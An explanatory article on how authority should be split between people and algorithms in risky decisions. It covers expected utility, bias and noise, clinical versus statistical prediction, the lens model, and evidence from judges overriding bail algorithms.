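# Human–machine teams in risky decisions: when the machine should lead and when the human should

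## The question and its basic concepts

Human–machine decision-making is the sharing of choices between people and automated systems. Computer programs now read medical scans, score loan applicants, warn pilots of collisions and forecast storms, usually alongside a person who does the same job or used to do it. Researchers who study such teams ask, among other things, who should hold authority, meaning the power to make the decision that takes effect rather than advise on it. The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop" who can approve or reject what the machine proposes. Kahn (2025) questioned this safeguard in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI*, a column for the magazine Fortune, writing that the problem is often the humans.

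A dermatologist looking at a dark mole has to decide whether to remove it. A program trained on thousands of photographs can make the same decision. Suppose the doctor estimates the chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at 3% and the program estimates it at 0.5%, a large enough gap to change what happens to the patient. Who should make the final decision? The clinic could let the doctor override the program, meaning depart from its recommendation, or it could let the program's answer stand. The better arrangement plausibly depends on how often each is wrong, how much harm the mistakes do, and whether this mole resembles the ones in the photographs.

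### Chance, missing knowledge and expected utility

The choice about the mole is a risky decision, meaning a choice among options whose consequences nobody knows for certain in advance. The standard theory of how to make one is expected utility, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability *p* and a number *u* for how good or bad it would be (its utility), and picks the option with the highest sum:

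expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the mole does 1 unit of harm in pain, scarring and money, whether or not it is a melanoma, and that leaving a melanoma in place does 100 units. If *p* is the probability of melanoma, leaving the mole has an expected harm of 100 × *p*, so removal is better whenever *p* is above 1%. The doctor's estimate of 3% gives an expected harm of 3 units, so the doctor operates. The program's estimate of 0.5% gives 0.5 units, which favors leaving the mole in place. Here the doctor and the program use the same figures for harm and differ only in the probability. They could also agree on the probability and differ on the figure of 100, and more photographs would not resolve that disagreement.

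Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the event itself, and more knowledge would not remove it. Whether a careful driver will have an accident next year is largely a matter of chance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better theory could reduce it. Uncertainty about whether a mole is a melanoma is epistemic, because the mole already is or is not one and a laboratory can find out.

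Economists often use a different distinction, which goes back to Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight kept the word "risk" for situations in which people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they cannot form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The distinction matters in practice because a business that knows the probabilities, such as an insurer, can spread its losses over many ventures and, as Knight pointed out, treat them as a fixed cost.

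Knight held, though, that the distinction makes no difference to how a person acts in a single case, because the person turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it. The distinction does affect what evidence is available about the decision-maker. A program that learns from past cases needs a group of similar instances, and a novel case (one unlike those its makers used to build or train the program) has no such group. The human's judgment has no track record on that kind of case either. Knight did not think people could make up for this by introspection. In his view, ordinary people have little sense of what their own opinions are worth, and they believe in their luck most firmly when they are betting on their own judgment.

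### Bias and noise

Someone who judges many cases can err by leaning or by scattering. Bias is error that leans in one direction across many judgments, and noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same or similar cases. A common measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between each judgment and the truth. For repeated judgments of one quantity it splits exactly:

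mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average judgment minus the truth, and variance, the measure of noise, is the average squared distance of the judgments from their own average. Each error is the sum of (judgment − average judgment) and (average judgment − truth). When these sums are squared and averaged over all the judgments, the cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. If a repair will really cost 100 and two assessors estimate 104 and 116, their average is 110 and the bias is 10. Each estimate is 6 away from the average, so the variance is 36. The squared errors are 16 and 256, and their mean is 136, which equals the squared bias of 100 plus the variance of 36.

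An ordinary statistical program always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so its variance on a repeated case is zero. It may still be biased, and it then repeats that bias on every similar case. A person with a smaller bias can do worse than the program because their answers vary. For example, a person with a bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 12 has a mean squared error of 25 + 144 = 169, while a program with a constant bias of 10 and no other error has a mean squared error of 100.

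Psychologists also use "bias" for the habits of thought behind many such errors. In *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making*, a literature review by engineers at Tsinghua University, Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2022) name three that affect how people judge likelihoods and consequences. Representativeness is the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type, so a mole that looks like the textbook picture seems dangerous even if most moles of that appearance are harmless. Availability is the habit of judging by how easily examples come to mind, so a doctor who missed a melanoma last month may now suspect it too often. Anchoring keeps an estimate too close to whatever number came first, such as a colleague's guess. These habits can produce noise as well as a lean in one direction, because two doctors who start from different colleagues'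 guesses will end up further apart than they should be.

### Matching the research to the uncertainty

The review by Xiong and colleagues links the roles of human and machine to the level of uncertainty. People have biases, get tired and can process only so much information, while machines perform well within the scope they were designed for and much less reliably outside it. Medicine illustrates both weaknesses. Statistical formulas have a long record of beating doctors' diagnostic judgment, but according to the review, doctors consistently outperform AI on outliers and on new, complex or rare symptoms. The review cites two articles from 2020 for the doctors' advantage and gives no error rates.

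They then sort the opportunities for research by how uncertain the decision is. When uncertainty is low, research should focus on algorithms. Either people approve decision rules and programmers code them, or the machine is trained on enough data to reach the accuracy its users want. From then on, the machine produces stable output, unaffected by emotion or mental overload, and support goes only from machine to human.

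As uncertainty rises, people can explain less of the past data, either because the event is inherently random or because they do not understand it. Modellers respond with more complex algorithms, which are prone to overfitting (fitting accidents of the past data that will not recur) and tend to be "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow. A person who cannot see how a machine reached its answer has little basis for deciding when to accept it, so the research becomes human-centred and focuses on explainability and trust.

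The scheme leaves out a practical limit on explanations, which is the time available to read them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, distinguishes explanations, which look back at the logic behind a recommendation, from displays that show what the system is doing at the moment. The committee thinks that people under time pressure decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations help chiefly by improving their understanding for the next occasion. A dermatologist can read an explanation before operating, but a pilot with a few seconds to react mostly cannot.

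Xiong and colleagues want research on highly uncertain decisions to centre on human–machine collaboration, for two reasons. First, people are prone to bias, and machines can process large amounts of data consistently and correct for biases. When the two disagree, the machine should be able to explain why the human judgment is wrong by identifying the bias at work, the missing information and the options the person has not explored. Second, machines are weak on highly uncertain and rare cases, where people can draw on intuition and experience, adapt, and apply reasoning from one task to another.

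The review maps opportunities for research. It does not propose a rule that machines should lead when uncertainty is low and humans when it is high. It reports no experiment of its own and tests no rule for allocating authority. The first open research question it lists is what criteria should determine whether a human, a machine or the two together hold authority in a risky decision.

In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature to help organisations choose between letting AI complete a task, letting it advise, and having it work back and forth with a person. They found several researchers arguing that greater uncertainty is more reason to keep a human involved, because people cope with it through rules of thumb, experience and intuition. They also note that uncertainty makes both humans and machines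 slower and less accurate. Rising uncertainty therefore gives the human the advantage only if the machine's performance declines faster than the human's.

The research map is also hard to turn into a rule because the reasons for collaboration favour different leaders. In a disagreement, the machine's answer should prevail if the danger is human bias, and the human's should prevail if the danger is a rare case that the machine cannot handle. On this account, both dangers are present in the same highly uncertain decisions, so "collaborate" does not settle what to do when the doctor's estimate is 3% and the program's is 0.5%.

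Second, the scheme counts both inherent randomness and lack of understanding as high uncertainty. A machine's weakness on rare cases comes from lack of understanding, particularly of novel situations, but a decision can be highly uncertain without being novel. For example, an insurer with records on millions of drivers is still very uncertain whether a particular driver will crash next year. That uncertainty is mostly due to chance, and a person who studies the driver's file has no obvious way to do better than the statistics.

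### Dividing work by ability or by risk

Attempts to divide work between people and machines are much older than modern AI. The National Research Council (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked what each does better, so as to plan the future of air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report, and engineers still call the result Fitts's list. It credits humans with six advantages over the machines of the day:

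- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from particular facts to general principles
- exercising judgment

Machines had five strengths: responding quickly and smoothly to signals, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

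If the list is used to decide who should lead, it gives routine cases to machines and unforeseen ones to people, which is close to the rule one might draw from Xiong and colleagues seventy years later. Some of its entries have held up better than others. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that reasoned inductively, whereas machine learning is induction from data on a very large scale. The working group did warn that it could not foresee what machines people would build. A more basic problem is that broad abilities may be the wrong thing to compare. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes systems such as large language models as superhuman on some tasks and brittle on others, often for reasons that users cannot see. A clinic that knew such a system was good at "reasoning" in general would still know little about how well it would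 assess a particular mole.

The 1951 report also argues that, other things being equal, whoever is best informed should decide, and that people should make decisions close to the source of the information. This argument has lasted better than the list. A pilot, for example, can see ice forming on the aircraft when the controller on the ground cannot. In a human–machine team, the human may similarly have private information, meaning facts the human has and the machine lacks, such as a patient's remark that the mole has changed since the spring.

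The other argument is that people are poor monitors. The National Research Council concluded that they grow bored and inattentive over long quiet periods, and that someone who has not been following the air traffic cannot decide intelligently when an emergency comes. It proposed that machines should generally monitor humans, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This would give the machine a veto in the kind of high-stakes situation where many people would want a human to have the final say.

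Saenz, Revilla and Simón (2020), in *Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams*, drew on more than 20 company case studies and divided decisions along two dimensions. The first is whether the process is closed, meaning that people have identified all the relevant variables and fixed the rules in advance, or open, meaning that the problem is not well defined and some variables may be unknown. The second is the level of risk, which they define to include both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Combining the two dimensions gives four arrangements.

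| Process | Risk | The human's role | Who holds authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Low | Foreman, who makes occasional adjustments | The machine | Self-driving warehouse vehicles |
| Closed | High | Sentinel, who watches for trouble | The machine, until the human steps in | Delivery drones over dense areas |
| Open | Low | Coach, who trains the system | Can shift in either direction | Choosing social media influencers for a product |
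| Open | High | Companion, in a long-term peer relationship | The human | Radiology |

Openness is close to epistemic uncertainty, so this scheme avoids treating chance alone as a reason for human control. It also adds stakes, which the map in Xiong and colleagues does not vary. Its weak point is the sentinel arrangement, in which the machine does the work and a person stays alert for rare trouble. The National Research Council had called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. Saenz and colleagues' case studies illustrate the four arrangements, but the article does not compare error rates between them.

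### Fewest errors or smallest loss

Some invented numbers help to show how stakes and rarity interact. Suppose a machine and a person could each decide every case in a long series, in which 98% of cases are common and 2% are rare. The machine errs on 5% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones. The person errs on 12% and 20%. Overall the machine's error rate is

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.057

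or 5.7%, and the person's is

0.98 × 0.12 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.1216

or about 12.2%. Anyone who judged by overall accuracy would put the machine in charge, and by a wide margin.

Suppose an error on a rare case does 50 times as much harm as an error on a common one. Expected loss is expected utility with the sign reversed, and is calculated here by multiplying the probability of each kind of error by its harm and adding the results. If a common error counts as 1 unit of harm, the machine's expected loss per case is 0.049 + 50 × 0.008 = 0.449. The person's is 0.1176 + 50 × 0.004, or about 0.318, which is lower even though the person makes more than twice as many errors. Perfect routing, with every common case going to the machine and every rare one to the person, would do better still.

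| Who decides | Errors | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 5.7% | 0.449 |
| Human decides everything | 12.2% | 0.318 |
| Machine decides common cases, human rare ones | 5.3% | 0.249 |

Whether the machine or the human does better depends on how much worse a rare error is than a common one. They break even when a rare error is about 17 times as bad, and below that ratio the machine should decide if only one of them can. High stakes alone do not favour the human, because if every error became 50 times as bad, both losses would grow by the same factor and the machine would stay ahead. In the example, the human has an advantage because the worst errors occur in the cases where the human is more reliable than the machine.

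The frequency of rare cases also matters. At a cost ratio of 50, the human has the lower expected loss once rare cases exceed about 0.7% of the total. If all errors were equally serious, rare cases would have to make up more than a quarter of the total for this to be true.

In practice, error rates on rare cases are the hardest to measure. A trial of 1,000 decisions would contain about 20 such cases, so error rates of 40% and 20% would mean eight mistakes against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a truly novel case, there may be no trial. This is Knight's problem again, and it affects the estimate for the human as much as the one for the machine.

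Routing has a requirement of its own: someone or something has to recognise the rare case before anyone decides it. Let *s* be the share of rare cases that the router correctly sends to the human, and *f* the share of common cases that it sends there by mistake. If the error rates stay as they were, the expected loss is

0.449 − 0.2*s* + 0.0686*f*

Perfect routing has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, which again gives 0.249. A router that catches half of the rare cases and wrongly diverts a tenth of the common ones gives about 0.356, which is better than the machine alone but worse than leaving everything to the human. With that rate of false alarms, the router must catch roughly 69% of the rare cases before splitting the work is better than leaving it all to the human. Missing a rare case does more harm here than a false alarm, so a sensible router would err towards sending too many cases to the human,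 at least until the human's time became the constraint.

In selective automation, the machine handles some cases alone and a person handles the rest. Designers usually divide the cases by the machine's confidence. Xiong and colleagues describe a system for chest X-rays in which the algorithm attaches a probability to its finding and a human checks the cases with lower confidence. This works to the extent that the machine's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. It can fail on a novel case, because a program may assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data. A person might notice what the program missed, but only by looking at the case, and a person who looks through all the common cases to find the rare 2% is monitoring the machine again.

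## Clinical judgment and statistical formulas

People began comparing human judgment with mechanical rules before there were computers to run them. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the crime, the sentence and the offender's age, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, whereas the count gave an answer for every case.

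In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl posed the general question of whether an expert or a formula should combine the facts about a person to make a prediction. Under either method, people may collect the facts, which can include impressions such as an interviewer's rating. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, once a statistical error in one study was discovered.

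In several of these studies, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked. In one from 1943, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from test scores, school records, an eight-page personal form, notes from a preliminary interview and an interview of their own. The formula used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. It was roughly as accurate as the counsellors for female students and more accurate for male students.

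When Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences, with much the same result. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In an earlier report on the same collection, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 8 that favoured the clinician and 64 that were roughly level. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

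So almost half of the studies were draws. Grove and Meehl argue that a draw should count for the formula because it usually costs less, which is reasonable where the formula really would replace the expert's time. The clinicians had more information than the formula in a majority of the studies and never had less. The 8 studies that they won have no obvious feature in common, so they do not identify a kind of case that people should keep. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the results are little guide to how well people do when they pick their cases, which matters for dividing the work.

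Later reviews show less of an advantage for statistical formulas. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that diagnostic rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgment. Generally, one method missed fewer diagnoses and the other cleared more patients. No rule did better than the doctors on both counts, so the choice between them depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

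### The lens model

The usual explanation of why formulas win comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A doctor cannot see directly whether a mole is cancerous and has to judge through cues such as its size, colour and border. A researcher can fit one linear formula that predicts the truth from the cues and a second that predicts the doctor's judgments from the same cues. Comparing the two gives the lens model equation:

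rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the truth and the first formula's predictions.
- Rₛ is consistency, the correlation between the doctor's judgments and the second formula's predictions.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the doctor gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
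- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero when the doctor picks up something real that the formulas omit.

The equation follows from splitting both the truth and the judgment into a part that the cues predict and a leftover. The leftovers are uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation between judgment and truth has only two sources. The first term comes from the correlation between the predicted parts, and the second from the correlation between the leftovers.

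Suppose C is zero, G is 0.9 and Rₑ is 0.8. A perfectly consistent doctor would have an achievement of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the doctor instead gives colour a lot of weight on some days and little on others, so that Rₛ falls to 0.75, achievement drops to 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54, although the doctor's average weights are as good as before.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Average achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79, consistency at 0.80 and C at only 0.05. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes from lens model research that inconsistency typically limits human judgment more than cognitive bias does. That may well be right, but the equation is a poor test of it, because a constant bias doesn't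 affect correlations. For example, overstating every risk by ten percentage points would not lower a doctor's achievement score.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that neither matching nor consistency was related to how predictable the environment was (the correlations were −0.01 and 0.08). If C is zero, a judge's achievement is Rₑ multiplied by G × Rₛ, while a formula with the best weights achieves Rₑ. The judge therefore reaches about the same fraction of the formula's accuracy, 0.66 on average, whether the outcome is easy or hard to predict. Weak cues reduce the accuracy of both in proportion, so high uncertainty alone is no reason to hand the decision from one to the other. This changes only if the human has information outside the cues, which would show up in C.

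### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

If inconsistency is the problem, a formula based only on experts' own judgments should be able to outperform them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, set out when this would work, using data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic from their profiles on a personality test. A linear formula fitted to a psychologist's judgments reproduces the average weight the psychologist gave each test score, without using the correct diagnoses. Even so, the formula predicted the actual diagnosis better than the psychologist did for 26 of the 29 psychologists, according to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

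Psychologists call this bootstrapping. In the lens model, the formula keeps the judge's G and has an Rₛ of exactly 1, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ. This averages 0.64 across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, against 0.55 for the judges. The formula also leaves out anything the judge knew that was not in the cues, so at the average values above, a judge with a C of more than about 0.35 would beat it. Average C rose to 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues for themselves, which suggests that they were using real information that the researchers had left out, but far too little to make up for their inconsistency.

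In one published exception, from 1979, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the models of them. But after Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, some of which were very skewed, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected the results of 31 studies for measurement error and other design flaws, and the advantage of the models grew. Achievement varied widely across the studies they listed. It was 0.75 for magazine staff forecasting advertising sales and −0.01 for psychologists and case managers predicting which prisoners would be violent.

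Dawes went further and dropped the fitted weights. The University of Oregon wanted to predict how its teachers would later rate its psychology graduate students, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. A formula with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of students not used to fit it. Putting the three measures on the same scale and adding them gave a correlation of 0.48. The correlation for the admissions committee's own ratings was 0.19, but this figure is somewhat unfair to the committee because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students and excludes the applicants the committee liked least, whom it had turned away.

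Equal weights do well partly because good predictors tend to be positively correlated, so moderate changes in the weights hardly alter the ranking of cases. They also avoid the error in weights fitted to past cases. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases per predictor to outperform equal ones. With plenty of data, fitted weights should do better, and Grove and Meehl did find that weighted formulas performed best across the studies they collected.

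A formula still needs an expert to choose the cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought that people were much better at this than at combining the cues. The clearest example is a study in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the individual features they had recorded did predict survival.

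### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the main argument for letting people override a formula. In his example, a formula predicts with high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, since a broken leg will probably keep him at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the statistician's sample may not include any.

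Meehl nevertheless thought that such exceptions should be rare, because most supposed exceptions are less clear-cut than a broken leg. Others can check that a leg is broken, and the injury will almost certainly keep the person from going to the cinema. By contrast, a clinician who departs from a formula because a patient seemed guarded in an interview is relying on a doubtful observation and a doubtful theory about what it means.

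Improving on a formula by overriding it is also harder than it looks. Suppose a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and an expert can reverse any of its answers. Each reversal adds a correct answer if the formula was wrong and removes one if it was right.

| Cases the expert reverses | Formula's errors among them | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| 20 chosen at random | 4 | 68 |
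| 20 chosen with some skill | 8 | 76 |
| The 5 clearest exceptions | 4 | 83 |

The expert in the third row finds the formula's errors at twice the rate expected by chance, but the expert's overrides still make the results worse. If all mistakes are equally harmful, an override helps on average only when the formula is more likely than not to be wrong about that case.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a statistical rule find too many exceptions to it. They describe a study in which clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule identified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians identified 58%. When the experienced clinicians also saw the rule's answers, they identified 75%. The advice helped them, but the rule alone still did better, a result called augmentation without synergy. Dawes,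 Faust and Meehl suspected that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, though in 1989 nobody had tested this adequately. Field evidence has since come from bail courts, where judges can depart from an algorithm's recommendation.

Meehl had in mind a formula with a handful of inputs. A modern language model learns from a great deal of text about broken legs, so it could correct its prediction if someone told it about the injury. In that case the human's advantage is knowing that the leg is broken, and the person could give the model that information without taking over the decision.

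### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other experienced professionals, agreed on two conditions for reliable expert intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must have stable relationships between cues and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a good guide to whether these conditions hold.

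A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where a good player cannot know the next card, but the odds are stable and the player learns them over years of play.

Feedback is often missing even in ordinary work. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because patients see someone else or don't come back. Even knowing the outcome may not be enough. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, the most effective feedback was information about how the cues actually relate to the outcome, which a doctor seldom gets from seeing one patient recover.

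Rare cases seldom meet the second condition, almost by definition. A doctor who sees a disease only twice in a career cannot learn to recognise it by practice. Simulation can help, but only if its builder already understands how the rare case behaves.

A broken leg is rare in the cinema records, but people have ample experience of injuries and what injured people can do. They seem to get the case right by applying that familiar knowledge to an unfamiliar situation. This suggests a stricter standard for overriding the formula in rare cases than in common ones. The person should be able to name the unusual fact and the well-established relationship that makes it matter. An experienced firefighter's unexplained sense of danger may deserve trust in a kind of fire the firefighter has seen a hundred times, but not in a new kind.

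### Simple rules when data are scarce

The research so far mostly assumes that good judgment means weighing all the cues and adding them up. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticises the regression version of the lens model for concentrating on how accurate people's judgments are and neglecting how they reach them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people often use much simpler rules, and that these can be more accurate than complex models.

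Take-the-best is a simple rule for choosing between two options. To decide which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable cue, such as whether either is a capital. If that cue separates them, the person decides on it alone; otherwise the person moves on to the next cue. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on 20 sets of real data in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999). On the data used to fit the methods, multiple regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%.

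A simple rule can beat a flexible model when there are few past cases, because error depends on both bias and variance. A flexible model can match almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but its estimates change a good deal from one small sample to the next. A simple rule may be wrong in a fixed way but barely change between samples. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is always 9, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 180 divided by the number of past cases. With 10 cases, the flexible model's squared error is 18, twice that of the simple rule. The errors are equal at 20 cases, and at 60 the flexible model's error falls to 3. Equal weights also succeed because they don't have to be estimated, so they don't vary between samples.

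Xiong and colleagues describe modellers turning to more complex algorithms as uncertainty rises. Gigerenzer advises turning to simpler ones, at least when the uncertainty comes from scarce data. This advice may not strengthen the case for human authority, because take-the-best is itself an algorithm, and a computer can follow it without the lapses that made human judges so much less accurate. The advice better supports keeping people who already use a good simple rule than replacing them with a complicated system trained on too few cases. Even then, somebody has to know which cue to check first, and with very few past cases the ranking of cues will depend largely on an expert's understanding of the subject.

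## Judges who override bail algorithms

American bail courts have produced much better evidence on whether experts override formulas too often. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, the judge first sees a recommendation and a risk score, which a program calculates from facts such as age and criminal record. The judge may override the recommendation in either direction.

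A bail judge's legal task is to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Misconduct means failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ends. The judge should not assess guilt or hand out punishment. This narrow aim makes it easier to tell whether judges or algorithms decide better.

The best-known early result came from New York City, where Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42% with no change in crime rates. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that such comparisons are between judges working without an algorithm and an algorithm deciding alone. Courts rarely face that choice because judges usually keep the final say, so it is more practical to ask whether their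 overrides improve on the algorithm.

### The missing outcomes

A court can learn whether a defendant would misbehave on release only if the judge releases that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It complicates any comparison between a judge and an algorithm, because the algorithm would have released some of the people whom the judge detained. Estimating how those people would have behaved from released defendants with the same score is unreliable, since the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

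*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) exam 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as prior convictions and pending charges and converts them to scores from 1 to 6. A score of 6 for the risk of new crime leads to a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

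The judges worked in rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge's defendants should therefore have had about the same average risk. If a judge had released everyone, no outcomes would be missing, and the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would show the average risk of the whole group. No judge released everyone over the full caseload, but release rates ran from just above 70% to over 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if judges had released everyone.

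They then repeated the exercise using only the defendants below a given risk score, to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released exactly those people. For the defendants it recommended releasing, the figure was 13.8%.

Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

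### Comparing at equal release rates

A judge can also depart from a recommendation out of leniency or strictness, without disagreeing about who is dangerous. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues built on Kleinberg's approach and compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

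Both rates cover only released defendants. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, the judge is compared with an algorithm that releases the 90% with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different cut-off gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge picked the wrong people to release.

On average the difference was 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the typical misconduct rate. After adjusting for chance variation in the judges' results, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of defendants. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the working paper. The version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 repeats the 90% and 10% in its abstract and describes most judges' overrides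 as no better than random.

The lottery comparison is the most surprising result and the least certain. A lottery would produce 14.7% misconduct at any release rate, while the actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. Taken literally, these figures mean the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7% comes from extending a line, and its standard error is one percentage point. The standard error on the 69% is 14 points, compared with 6 on the 90%.

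The algorithm was not an especially good predictor, since following its recommendations would have reduced misconduct only from 14.7% to 13.8%. About half of the 2.4-point gap is the algorithm's advantage over a lottery, and the rest is how much worse the judges did than a lottery. When the researchers substituted a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

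According to the working paper, the city could release every defendant and have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. This is true of the rate among released defendants, but the number of incidents would rise. The city now releases 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released commit misconduct, which is about 13 of every 100 defendants. If everyone were released, it would be about 15.

Judges might have different priorities, such as caring more about violence than about missed court dates, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed appearances, only new arrests or only new arrests for violence, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

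### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues labelled a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill label was therefore generous, since it included even a judge with an 85% chance of being worse than the algorithm. Even so, low-skill judges had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the algorithm's, while high-skill judges had rates 1.5 points below it.

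The high-skill judges did not override the algorithm less often than the other judges, and they did not differ reliably in experience, sex, race, politics or legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, though the margin of error is wide.

Both groups also weighed the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers built a model of each group from its past decisions, much as Goldberg did with clinical psychologists, and the two models performed almost identically. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, which is the usual result in the older research. The high-skill judges did better than theirs, so something outside the model's inputs was helping them.

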